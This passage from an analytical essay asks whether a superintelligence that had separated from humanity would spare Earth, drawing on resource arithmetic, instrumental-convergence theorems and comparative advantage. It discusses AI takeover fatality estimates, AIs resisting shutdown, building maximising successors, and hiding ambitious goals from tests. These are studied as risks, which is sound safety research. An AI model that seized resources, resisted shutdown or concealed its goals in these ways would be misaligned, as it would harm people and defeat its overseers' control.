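Abundance would protect H if the agent could get everything it wanted from other regions. For example, if it didn't care about the state of the thousand extra regions, it could burn three of their cells, turn all of A into 1s, and have no use for H. Benson-Tilsen and Soares exclude this case by assuming that the agent wants something in every region except H. The abundance argument is therefore much stronger for a superintelligence with a satiable goal, meaning one it can fully meet with limited resources.

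### What Earth would yield

Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with area *πR*<sup>2</sup>, where *R* is its radius. At Earth's distance *d*, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4*πd*<sup>2</sup>, so Earth's share is *R*<sup>2</sup>/4*d*<sup>2</sup>. Earth's radius is 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is 150 billion metres, so the share is about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Earth therefore receives roughly 170,000 terawatts, more than 8,000 times what people use.

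A superintelligence could take this light without visiting Earth. A Dyson swarm inside Earth's orbit would capture it by default, and letting it through would require some effort. Doing so might also mean giving up more sunlight than the usual figure suggests. Because the Sun is a wide disc, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 860,000 kilometres across to give Earth its full sunlight. About 14 millionths of the Sun's output would pass through that gap, and nearly all of it would miss Earth. The superintelligence would have to build more collectors farther out to catch the light that missed Earth.

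Taking Earth's rock would require far more work. Pulling a uniform planet apart against its own gravity takes 3*GM*<sup>2</sup>/5*R* of energy, where *M* is the planet's mass, *R* its radius, and *G* here is the gravitational constant. For Earth this is about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, which the Sun emits in about a week. A superintelligence using 1% of the Sun's output, with no waste, would need about two years.

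Taking Earth apart would need about 10 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. If a kilogram of Earth became a solar collector that produced 100 watts, it would generate that much energy in a little over four days. Mercury would be a better place to start, since taking it apart needs only about a seventh as much energy per kilogram. It also contains enough matter to cover a sphere around the Sun as wide as Earth's orbit with more than a kilogram per square metre. So a superintelligence could probably build a complete swarm of collectors without touching Earth's rock, but the swarm would still block Earth's sunlight.

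Living things are a much smaller source of energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other organisms on it hold about 10<sup>8</sup> joules of chemical energy. Over all of Earth's land, that chemical energy would amount to about 24 years of present human energy use. The Sun emits that much in about 40 millionths of a second. Burning forests might therefore be useful to an industry still confined to Earth, but it would give a superintelligence with a Dyson swarm little reason to come back.

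Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that taking Earth's resources would be more effort than it is worth, given how easily people already get a surplus from the biosphere. This seems right for sunlight, but for rock it depends on what the superintelligence would do with more matter once it had all the light it could collect.

### Arnault's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth's sunlight just because it had plenty of other resources. He compares asking it to leave a gap in its swarm of solar collectors, so that sunlight could reach Earth, to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 and expecting him to pay because he is rich. Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods company LVMH, had about $170 billion in 2024, and $77.18 is the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light.

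But Arnault does give money away. In the comments on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Zack Davis objected that anyone who expected Arnault to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another commenter put Arnault's giving at about $100 million. That is roughly 0.06% of his $170 billion, a proportion more than a million times as large as Earth's share of the Sun's light.

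Arnault gives money to causes he chooses, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and he probably would not choose to give any to you. Yudkowsky's follow-up argues similarly that if Arnault gave $77 to things at random, his money would run out after about two billion gifts, far fewer than the number of things he could give to. A commenter replied that people would only be asking to keep something they already had, not for a random gift.

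The comparison does refute the inference that a superintelligence would leave Earth's resources alone because the solar system is large, and Yudkowsky says that is all it is meant to do. He grants that a superintelligence that wanted people to live could easily spare the resources. The disagreement is about whether it would want that.

### Would it care even slightly?

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of what the AI would lose by sparing them would come from delay. An industry growing as fast as possible would wreck Earth's climate, and he thinks keeping the planet liveable would slow that growth by closer to a month than a year. With so little at stake, even a tiny preference for or against humans would outweigh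 the resources.

Christiano argues that tiny preferences are common. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, sparing strangers they hardly care about, and respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI's preferences would also come from a messy process, and he knows of no convincing account of AI psychology in which it would reliably not care at all. He still thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mainly because AIs might fight each other, kill people to win power, or want something incompatible with human life.

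Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that is truly indifferent, and that he hadn't thought much about the other cases. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humans, which he would still count as killing everyone. People who set out to preserve nature might likewise redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered, and it would no longer be the nature they started with.

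Christiano and Soares therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that a fully indifferent AI would probably kill people, and that it is plausible an AI would have some slight concern for them. Christiano seems right that it would be odd to rule out any such concern, but Soares has the stronger argument about how many different things an AI could be slightly concerned about.

Ryan Greenblatt gave newer estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* in autumn 2025. He considers AIs that have acted against their developers' intentions and seized effectively all power. If nothing motivated them to keep humans alive, he expects that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. This leaves roughly a 70% chance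 that the motive exists and is enough. After adding deaths from the takeover itself, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die.

In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people from about 25% to about 35%. He also gave only a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about human survival for its own sake to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on it. He places more hope in outsiders, such as aliens who might reward an AI for having kept people alive. Another commenter put the chance that AIs would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10 to 15%.

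These are guesses with no data behind them, and Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort. They also concern AIs that have taken over, while a superintelligence that withdrew might never have taken over. They are still relevant because they are estimates of *V* in the test for staying away.

### Caring a little and caring enough

An agent that slightly values something may still devote no resources to it. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. Similarly, an AI could prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still never choose the humans when it had to give something up for them.

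Another commenter imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each human it kills, and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself and 10 for each star it gives to humans. If it killed eight billion people, it would lose eight billion points, as many as it would gain from using eight million stars. It would therefore leave the solar system alone to avoid killing them, but would never give them a second star. An AI like this sounds ideal for a stable separation.

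However, a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy of about a hundred billion stars. If sparing Earth delayed the AI's expansion enough to lose one galaxy, the AI would lose far more than eight billion points, so it would kill everyone. Greenblatt answers that he has in mind an AI that would set aside a billionth of its resources however rich it turned out to be. He notes that hardly anyone would kill everybody on Earth to gain a galaxy. Some commenters thought this was a human quirk that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share.

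An AI would sacrifice less by sparing Earth after separating than before, which is encouraging. At first it still depends on Earth's factories, so each month of delay sets back its expansion everywhere. Once it has self-sufficient industry elsewhere, leaving Earth alone means giving up only one planet and a sliver of one star's light. The AI with the points would then give up less than 1,000 points to avoid losing eight billion. So a concern for people that was too weak to protect them before the AI's departure could be strong enough afterwards, if they survived that long. This makes no difference with an indifferent superintelligence, which wouldn't make even a small sacrifice for people.

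### Care that people would welcome

Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, and that keeping people alive in shelters would take even less. Keeping them only as uploads, minds copied from their brains and run as software, might take about a trillionth. An AI willing to devote one part in a hundred billion of its resources to humans might therefore keep them as uploads without preserving Earth.

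The ways of keeping people alive that use the fewest resources also involve the most contact with them, which fits poorly with the idea of separation. A superintelligence would have to round everyone up to put them in shelters or scan their brains. Yudkowsky points out that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for the whole species, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food would take much more, but a superintelligence that cared only about keeping people alive could still use most of Earth's light for itself.

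It might also satisfy its concern for people without any actual people. One commenter compared this to wanting a pet and getting a plush toy. At a weight of 2 in the Bit Universe, the agent values H more than anything else but still changes it into something its inhabitants didn't want.

Another comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that AIs trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. An AI with this motive would have no wish to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing humans alone, whatever it thought of them. This motive would support separation better than fondness, because it doesn't give the AI a reason to improve people or move them somewhere they would take fewer resources to support. But it is also more specific than slight concern, and nobody has shown that training reliably produces it.

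### What the model leaves out

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources, so nothing the agent does near Mercury can change the state of Earth. In reality, solar collectors near Mercury can darken Earth even if the agent never goes there. The model therefore makes the abundance argument look stronger than it is.

The model also has a perfect planner, which finds and uses every resource, however small, that could raise its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that a real system would have to rely on approximations. Greenblatt worries that an AI with a slight wish to keep people alive might never act on it, much as companies neglect cheap things that are nobody's priority. A superintelligence that owned a galaxy might likewise neglect to use Earth's rock, because the gain would be so small. But neglect would not protect Earth's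 sunlight, which Earth keeps only if somebody plans for it.

In the model, nobody on Earth fights back. In the debate on Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter argued that an AI taking people's atoms would have to overcome their resistance and break whatever laws protect them, and would gain a reputation among other AIs as a predator. It would benefit little, the commenter argued, because other matter would do almost as well. This is a fair reason to think that *C* would be high at first. But Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. If he is right, resistance would not protect Earth for long, but a superintelligence would also rarely need to kill people to be safe from them.

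The model has only one agent, and competition could greatly change Earth's value. A few days' head start adds almost nothing to what a whole society of AIs can eventually reach, but Christiano notes that it could win one of them a much larger share. To a competing AI, Earth's nearby factories and minerals might be worth far more than a billionth of its resources. The theorems also don't determine when an agent would take what it can use, because the model scores only the final state. All three theorems are consistent with a superintelligence leaving Earth alone for ten thousand years and then dismantling it.

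Experiments with AI agents could show which kind of concern they have. Researchers could put agents in a simulated economy beside a weaker party, let them grow richer, and record what they gave up to leave that party's property alone. If an agent kept giving up the same share of its wealth as it grew richer, that would be evidence for a lasting separation. If its restraint disappeared as the stakes grew, or if it moved the weaker party somewhere cheaper and treated its concern as satisfied, that would be evidence against one. Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence would come from how an AI-run industry designed its first large solar collectors. If it designed them to let sunlight reach other people before anyone asked, it would be making a sacrifice that an indifferent system has no reason to make.

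## Would its demand for resources stop growing?

A superintelligence that could get everything it wanted from the rest of the solar system would not need Earth's resources. But if its demand kept growing steadily, it would eventually use up even that very large supply.

### Forty-eight doublings

Suppose a superintelligence leaves with an industry that runs on 1 terawatt, about a twentieth of what people use now. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, so the industry's energy use would have to double about 48 times before it needed all the Sun's light. If it doubled every year, roughly the rate Binder estimates for an economy run by robots, that would take about 48 years. It would take about 97 years if it doubled every two years, and about 1,450 years if it doubled every 30 years, roughly as human energy use has since the 1960s.

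For most of that time, resources would seem plentiful. When the superintelligence was using 1% of the Sun's light, it would be fewer than seven doublings away from using all of it. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would offset only 20 doublings, so at the fastest rate, one doubling a year, it would delay the shortage by 20 years.

Exponential growth can't continue much beyond that point. The nearest other star is 4.2 light years away, and nothing travels faster than light. After *t* years of expansion, the superintelligence could have reached a sphere of volume at most 4*π*(*ct*)<sup>3</sup>/3, where *c* is the speed of light. This volume grows with the cube of time, so each doubling takes another 26% of the time already passed, which is 26 years after the first century and 2,600 years after the first ten thousand. A century of yearly doublings would multiply demand by about 10<sup>30</sup>,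 but a sphere 100 light years in radius contains only about 15,000 stars.

Distant stars are also little help to machines that stay in the solar system. Once they were using everything else here, they could grow only by taking what was left, including Earth's sunlight. So unless their demand levelled off first, abundance would protect Earth for at most 48 doublings of that demand.

### If it stayed on Earth

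A superintelligence that separated but stayed on Earth, building in deserts or on the ocean floor, would have a problem with waste heat much sooner, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, so 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts of waste heat would add about 2.4 watts per square metre. That is close to the total warming influence of human pollution so far, and would eventually warm the planet by nearly 2 °C more.

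That much heat is 60 times present human energy use, or about six doublings. Energy use would reach that level in six years if it doubled every year, 12 years if it doubled every two, and nearly 180 if it doubled every 30. Four more doublings would bring the added heat to about 38 watts per square metre, enough to warm the surface by more than 10 °C even without feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air.

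Solar panels in a desert would still add heat, even though they use sunlight that would have arrived anyway. Desert sand reflects roughly a third of that light back into space, while a panel reflects about a tenth, so the panels would add about as much heat as they produced electricity. Land would also limit growth. Panels averaging 50 watts per square metre across the entire Sahara would produce about 460 terawatts, fewer than five doublings above what people use today.

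The ocean could absorb the heat for a while. If 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts spread evenly through all its water, the ocean would take about 150 years to warm by 1 °C. Two more doublings of power use would cut that time to less than 40 years. A superintelligence on Earth would therefore have to stop growing fairly soon or move its growth elsewhere to avoid overheating people it had never dealt with.

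### Goals that can be met

Demand would level off if all of a superintelligence's goals were satiable. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably not." They point out that a diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile oxygen. People's desire to make the world better is much harder to satisfy. Someone who wants both air and a better world can always use more resources, and so could an AI with a hundred satiable goals and one insatiable goal.

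They add that an AI might never be certain it had met its goal, so it might keep using resources to become slightly more certain. It might also want to protect something until the end of time, and so build defences against aliens who could arrive millions of years from now. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep checking that the car was red and building walls to stop anyone painting it blue.

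One unsatisfied preference is indeed enough to keep demand growing. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* reaches a similar conclusion about AIs that want a mixture of things. If 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a wish for power, then satisfying the 90% leaves the wish for power in charge of nearly everything the AI does next. (It would still have something to lose if people caught it.)

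The argument from lasting uncertainty is weaker, because the remaining gain can become tiny. Suppose the AI scores 1 if the car is red and 0 if it isn't, and sees a one-in-a-trillion chance that it isn't. All the resources in the universe could raise its expected score by at most a trillionth. If it valued leaving people alone at more than that, or thought a trip to Earth would put the car at greater risk, it would stay away. But an AI that was completely indifferent to people and saw no danger in the trip would still go.

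Defence is harder to dismiss as a reason for demand to keep growing. An AI that guards against accidents can stop adding defences once it has enough, because accidents don't become more capable. If it expects an intelligent opponent, the amount it needs depends on what the opponent can build, and there may be no obvious place to stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with a goal it could fully satisfy might need a whole galaxy to do so, or might see people as competitors or as possible builders of a rival. They expect such an AI to ruin Earth at the outset anyway, because it would start here. That last argument doesn't apply if the superintelligence has already left and people survived its departure.

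### Wanting more, but less and less

An AI could always want more and still care very little about getting it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. It suggests the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*αw*</sup>,

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and *α* determines how quickly extra wealth loses value. With *α* at 0.01, the AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe. The aim is to make it cheap to pay an AI with bad goals to cooperate instead of rebelling.

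Suppose that such an AI has left Earth and holds resources it values at $10,000. Its utility is 1 − *e*<sup>−100</sup>, so the most it could gain from anything else is *e*<sup>−100</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. If its chance of losing everything by returning to Earth were greater than that, it would stay away. But the curve never becomes flat, so the AI would come back for more if returning were perfectly safe. It would also come back if this made its existing wealth even slightly safer.

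Its decision would therefore depend almost entirely on safety, which could favour either course. Forethought discusses a related worry, that a risk-averse AI might take over the world to make its future more predictable. It replies that slightly higher pay would outweigh this motive, but people would no longer be paying a superintelligence that had separated from them. Forethought also concedes that payments won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain a rebellion would succeed.

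### Caring mainly about the near future

Growth requires giving something up now to have more later, so an impatient AI might not pursue it. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, *γ*. An AI with a *γ* of 0.9 per year values a reward next year at 90% of the same reward today. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses this idea to model an AI that humans might shut down. The AI gains from confronting them only if it is patient enough and would lose little from confrontation compared with the risk of shutdown. An impatient AI doesn't gain even when shutdown is quite likely, because it would give up reward now for later reward it hardly values.

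The same reasoning applies to expansion. If a superintelligence can double its industry in a year, investing is worthwhile whenever 2*γ* is greater than 1. Even an AI with a *γ* of 0.6, which values next year at 60% of this year, would keep building. The return is much lower once the speed of light limits its growth. After a century of spreading outward, the volume within reach grows by about 3% a year, so on this simple model an AI with a *γ* of 0.95 would stop. Moderate impatience could therefore end expansion between the stars without slowing the first 48 doublings.

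Impatience does little to protect Earth, because an impatient AI prefers resources that are close and quick to use. It might never leave. With a *γ* of 0.5, a payoff in ten years from a factory in the asteroid belt is worth about a thousandth of the same payoff now. If a superintelligence did leave, that would suggest it was fairly patient.

### Limited effort

A satisficer is an agent that accepts a good enough outcome instead of looking for the best one. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium." A lazy AI might find it easiest to build a harder-working AI to do its work, or to change itself into one.

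A satisficer accepts any plan that passes its threshold, which might include building a maximiser, an agent that always pursues the highest score. The maximiser would have no reason to turn itself back into a satisficer, so a small chance of this change at each decision can add up. If a satisficer made a thousand major decisions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of creating a maximiser, it would have about a 63% chance of creating at least one.

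But a satisficer won't necessarily pick a plan just because it passes the threshold. If it finds an easier one first, it can stop looking. Its goal might also include a limit, such as running an observatory on less than a gigawatt. If that limit covered whatever the AI built as well as the AI itself, a plan to build a servant that used up a star would fail the test.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a deeper reason for doubt in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*. They think a mind can plan more simply and stably if it just pushes the world in some direction than if it must also limit how far and how hard it pushes and avoid building anything that pushes harder. They therefore expect training to produce only superficial laziness, which a superintelligence would lose as it grew and modified itself. They describe this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem so far, but it is still a prediction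 about minds nobody has built.

*Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* also casts doubt on human examples, noting that many people who seem lazy grab lots of resources in a board game, and that most have never had an easy way to win a billion dollars or create brilliant servants. That is fair, but plenty of people who could afford to hire others to make them richer retire instead.

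Forethought's risk-averse AI has an advantage here over a satisficer. It ranks every outcome, so it isn't indifferent between finishing a job itself and handing its wealth to a reckless successor. Forethought also argues that such an AI would have little reason to abandon its preferences on reflection. They satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so nobody could lead the AI through a series of trades that was certain to leave it worse off. Unlike some risk-averse agents, it also wouldn't start gambling if it expected to face the same choice many times, because if it dislikes each of several independent gambles, it also dislikes taking them all together. This is a good reason to think the preferences would last once an AI had them, but it doesn't show that training can instil them in a superintelligence.

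### Withdrawal into a simulation

A superintelligence might also withdraw into a simulated world where it could have whatever it wanted. This would satisfy it only if it cared about its own experiences or rewards, and not if it wanted something outside the simulation, such as real paperclips.

Thorstad (2024) describes something similar in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, though he uses it to criticise a theorem and not as a forecast. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards, it is best for an agent to keep its options open. They argued that AIs would therefore tend to resist shutdown, since an AI that is off has no options. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large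 enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would tend to go in and stay there.

Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. A sophisticated agent might see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, but then the number of available states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument that it would resist shutdown also fails. Or the agent might enter Dreamland, in which case developers could make it safe by telling it about Dreamland. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the first option, so Dreamland gives little reason to expect a real superintelligence to withdraw.

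A superintelligence that lived in a simulation would still need somebody to maintain the hardware. The energy needed just to keep a simulation running is modest. A simulation that used a gigawatt for five billion years, roughly the Sun's remaining life, would need about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules, which the Sun emits in less than half a second. Accidents are also fairly easy to guard against. If the superintelligence kept 20 copies far apart, and each had an independent 10% chance of failing before the others could replace it, the chance of losing all of them at once would be 10<sup>−20</sup>.

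Protection against attack could take far more resources, since an opponent with enough machines could destroy any fixed number of copies. A superintelligence might therefore keep growing to defend itself even if it had no interest in the outside world. But hiding could be a better defence. A gigawatt installation inside a remote icy body would be much harder to find than a Dyson swarm, and growth would make it easier to see. The superintelligence would need unlimited resources to protect its hardware only if it expected opponents to keep getting stronger, and thought it could outbuild them but couldn't hide from them.

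The simulation might grow too. A superintelligence that always wanted its inner world to be larger or more detailed would need ever more computers. If it decided to save energy for a colder universe, it would use less in the meantime but might still want to collect and guard as much as possible.

### What the critics of instrumental convergence show

Nobody has proved that a superintelligence's demand must keep growing. Thorstad finds that the existing theorems don't even show that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. For example, the theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares show what happens if an AI gives the human region a low weight, but designers might build one that gives it a high weight. They might also limit how much utility the AI could get, or make it averse to risk. Thorstad also objects that the AI in these models is wise enough to defeat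 humanity but too simple to understand or respond to moral reasons against doing so.

These are fair criticisms of the theorems, but they don't show that demand would level off. They are also less reassuring about a superintelligence that has already left, because its designers' choices would still matter but the designers could no longer correct a weight they had set too low.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random and asks what it would probably do. In a single choice between two acts with different consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either. When there are more options or further choices to come, he finds that the AI leans towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, or give it more choices later. For example, an AI that can take a prize today or wait and choose from nine others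 will probably wait, all else equal, because today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that gathering resources and improving technology let an agent get more from its later choices. The commenter imagined an AI with a million steps to act in, which could improve its technology first and then make bigger changes to the world at every later step. Any two complete plans might be equally likely to suit random desires, but nearly all the best plans could still begin with better technology. Replying to an earlier version of the objection, Gallow had said that there are more plans of this kind but that they leave more to chance, and that he didn't know which effect would be larger. The commenter's distinction seems right, and it makes Gallow's result much less reassuring about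 long-term growth.

The bias against chance could even help keep away an agent that has left. Gallow notes that a plan to wipe people out might leave a lot to chance because nobody can be sure how they would respond, and the same is true of a plan to come back for their resources. But a bias that makes one option only somewhat more likely than another doesn't mean the AI will probably choose it.

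Tarsney distinguishes agents that are easy to please from agents that are hard to please, and the two would seek different powers. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten is certain to get an outcome it likes if it rules out the bad one, and has about a 92% chance if it boosts a good one. An agent that wants only one of the ten has about an 11% chance of getting it if it rules out another, and a 25% chance if it boosts the one it wants.

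An easily pleased superintelligence that had left would therefore want more resources mainly as insurance against a few bad outcomes, and a demanding one would want them to bring about the few outcomes it liked. Tarsney allows that even near-absolute power might not tempt an agent whose prospects were already very good, or one that would have to give up a lot to get it. An easily pleased superintelligence with the asteroid belt to itself might well be such an exception, though a demanding one probably would not be.

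### Finding out whether an AI can have enough

Researchers have begun to study how present AIs value gains, but they haven't yet shown that any AI has a satiable goal. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 50% chance of a larger one. The older model GPT-4.1 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at about 7.6 guaranteed tokens. GPT-5.6 and many other recent models were almost perfectly risk-neutral, though Claude Opus 5 was more cautious. Many of the newer models thus seemed to value twice the amount twice as highly, which is the opposite of satiation. But the choices were mostly hypothetical, and a model may be calculating expected values without wanting any tokens.

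Mikaelson and colleagues also note that they didn't separate dislike of risk from lack of interest in larger amounts. Someone who takes $40 instead of a 50% chance of $100 might dislike gambling, or might have no use for the other $60. To tell these apart, researchers could offer an AI more of what it wants with no risk. A risk-averse AI would accept the offer unless it already had enough.

In a post, Redwood Research proposes a test for preferences that take few resources to satisfy. Researchers would look for a guaranteed reward that an AI found about as attractive as a 99% chance of having its strongest such preference satisfied. They would keep providing that reward as long as they didn't catch the AI undermining them. When the post's author informally tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, offering $50 to charity, the model mostly denied having such preferences. An AI could also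 pass the test while hiding an ambitious goal. Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to restrain AIs that are vastly more powerful than people.

Training can at least change how an AI values resources. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training small models (9 to 31 billion parameters) to have a risk-averse character made them cautious in situations unlike those in training. Forethought reports that caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. It suggests training AIs on gambles below $1,000 and then testing them on gambles of up to $100,000. Even if they did well, they would remain untested at stakes anywhere near the value of a solar system.

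A more direct experiment would give AI agents a task they could finish, along with spare energy and computing power they could safely take unnoticed. If they finished the task and left the spare resources alone, even as taking them became easier, that would be good evidence of a satiable goal. If they kept stockpiling, checked their work endlessly or built harder-working successors, that would be evidence against one. Similarly, if an AI-run industry in space levelled off its energy use while easily captured sunlight was still available nearby, that would be much better evidence for a lasting separation than the amount of sunlight it had not yet used.

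## Would it want anything that humans produce?

Even a superintelligence with all the energy it wanted might come back for something that people make. Trade is probably the reason for returning that people would welcome most, and some writers hope it would also protect humanity, since destroying a useful supplier would be wasteful. They usually rely on comparative advantage, the idea, made famous by the economist David Ricardo, that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

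### Zinc for processors

Suppose a superintelligence can make 100 processors a day, or 100 tonnes of zinc, or any mixture in between. The human economy can make 1 processor a day or 10 tonnes of zinc. The superintelligence is better at both, but it gives up one processor for each tonne of zinc it makes, while people give up only a tenth of one. Both sides are better off if they trade zinc for processors at any rate between those two.

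Suppose each side at first splits its day equally between the two goods. People then switch entirely to zinc and sell 5 tonnes for 2 processors.

| | Superintelligence has | Humans have |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 50 processors, 50 tonnes | 0.5 processors, 5 tonnes |
| With trade | 53 processors, 50 tonnes | 2 processors, 5 tonnes |

If the superintelligence grew a thousandfold and the human economy didn't, the same deal would still bring it only 3 extra processors a day, on top of 50,000. Shipping the zinc to the asteroid belt and checking its quality could easily use up more than that. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares hiring humans to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of your ingredients, where the toddler's help may have negative value at any wage.

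The example also assumes that the superintelligence wants zinc. In late 2025 Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published an online tool that shows how ten people and ten AIs would divide up work. Lermen (2025), in *Comparative advantage and AI*, objected that the people in it end up making craft furniture and giving each other therapy, which are no use to an AI. If people produce nothing the other side wants, there is nothing to trade. (Krier had already said that comparative advantage alone would not make AI turn out well.)

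### Land and hay

Ricardo's theorem compares trading with being left alone, not with taking. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this comparison only makes sense if both parties own themselves and can refuse to deal. If the superintelligence's own machines could make 20 processors a day with the land and sunlight that people use, it would gain 20 by taking those resources and only 3 by trading.

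In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky writes that the labour of people in the Americas wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. A commenter on Lermen's post notes that colonists bought furs and deerskins on a large scale, and that Massachusetts at times accepted Native American shell beads as legal currency. The colonists also took the land, despite this trade. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have some protection, but gives no extra security to people who have none.

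The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which went to the glue factory when cars and tractors made their work worth less than their hay. *Learning more from horse employment history* imagines a horse that can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If it ploughs an acre, the tractor can haul 10 more ton-miles. But the farmer gains by keeping the horse only if those 10 ton-miles bring in more than the horse's upkeep.

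For a long time, technology increased demand for horses. The number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because railways needed horse-drawn carts to carry goods to and from stations. Then engines became good enough to replace horses at nearly everything, and by 1960 the US horse population was 85% below its peak. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but this didn't prevent the decline. Stables, vets and grooming probably hadn't become much cheaper.

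*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a simulated economy with fourteen workers. When AIs as capable as an average person enter, everyone keeps a job, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90. With more capable AIs, an all-AI firm eventually becomes cheaper than an all-human one as the AIs get better at coordinating, even if the humans accept the lowest wage that would keep them from leaving.

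Unlike horses, people can work for one another, so a human economy that grew its own food wouldn't need wages from a superintelligence. Keeping its land and sunlight would matter much more than selling to the superintelligence. But people who earned too little could also be outbid for those resources. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who concedes that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this with limits or taxes, but they could hardly tax a superintelligence they couldn't reach.

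### What ants could sell

People who think a superintelligence would have no interest in trade often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, replies in *We Don't Trade with Ants* that ants could do plenty of things worth trading for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving pests off crops, or carrying glue into a crack in a wall.

She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, and guesses that $5 would be enough to lure them away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram marsupial, it moves about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour, so the cafeteria could pay the ants enough to live well and still save money.

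Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell ants what they want or promise them anything in return, and an ant might not remember an agreement five minutes later. Even a very simple message would benefit both sides, such as telling the ants in a kitchen that they'll get a plate of honey in the garden if they leave. A superintelligence could talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply.

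Lermen finds Grace's argument weak. He says that even ants with a language couldn't understand a request to spy on a shipyard. He also says that people can't build robots as small as ants, while a superintelligence could build something better than a human. Grace partly anticipates this second objection. She accepts that AI will probably one day do everything people can do, whereas people still can't do everything ants can do. But she thinks even an unskilled creature can be useful by getting out of the way.

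Grace seems right that comparing humans to ants confuses weakness with uselessness. But if getting out of the way is the last service people have left to sell, a superintelligence will buy it only once it has already decided to use their land.

### Buying, taxing and stealing

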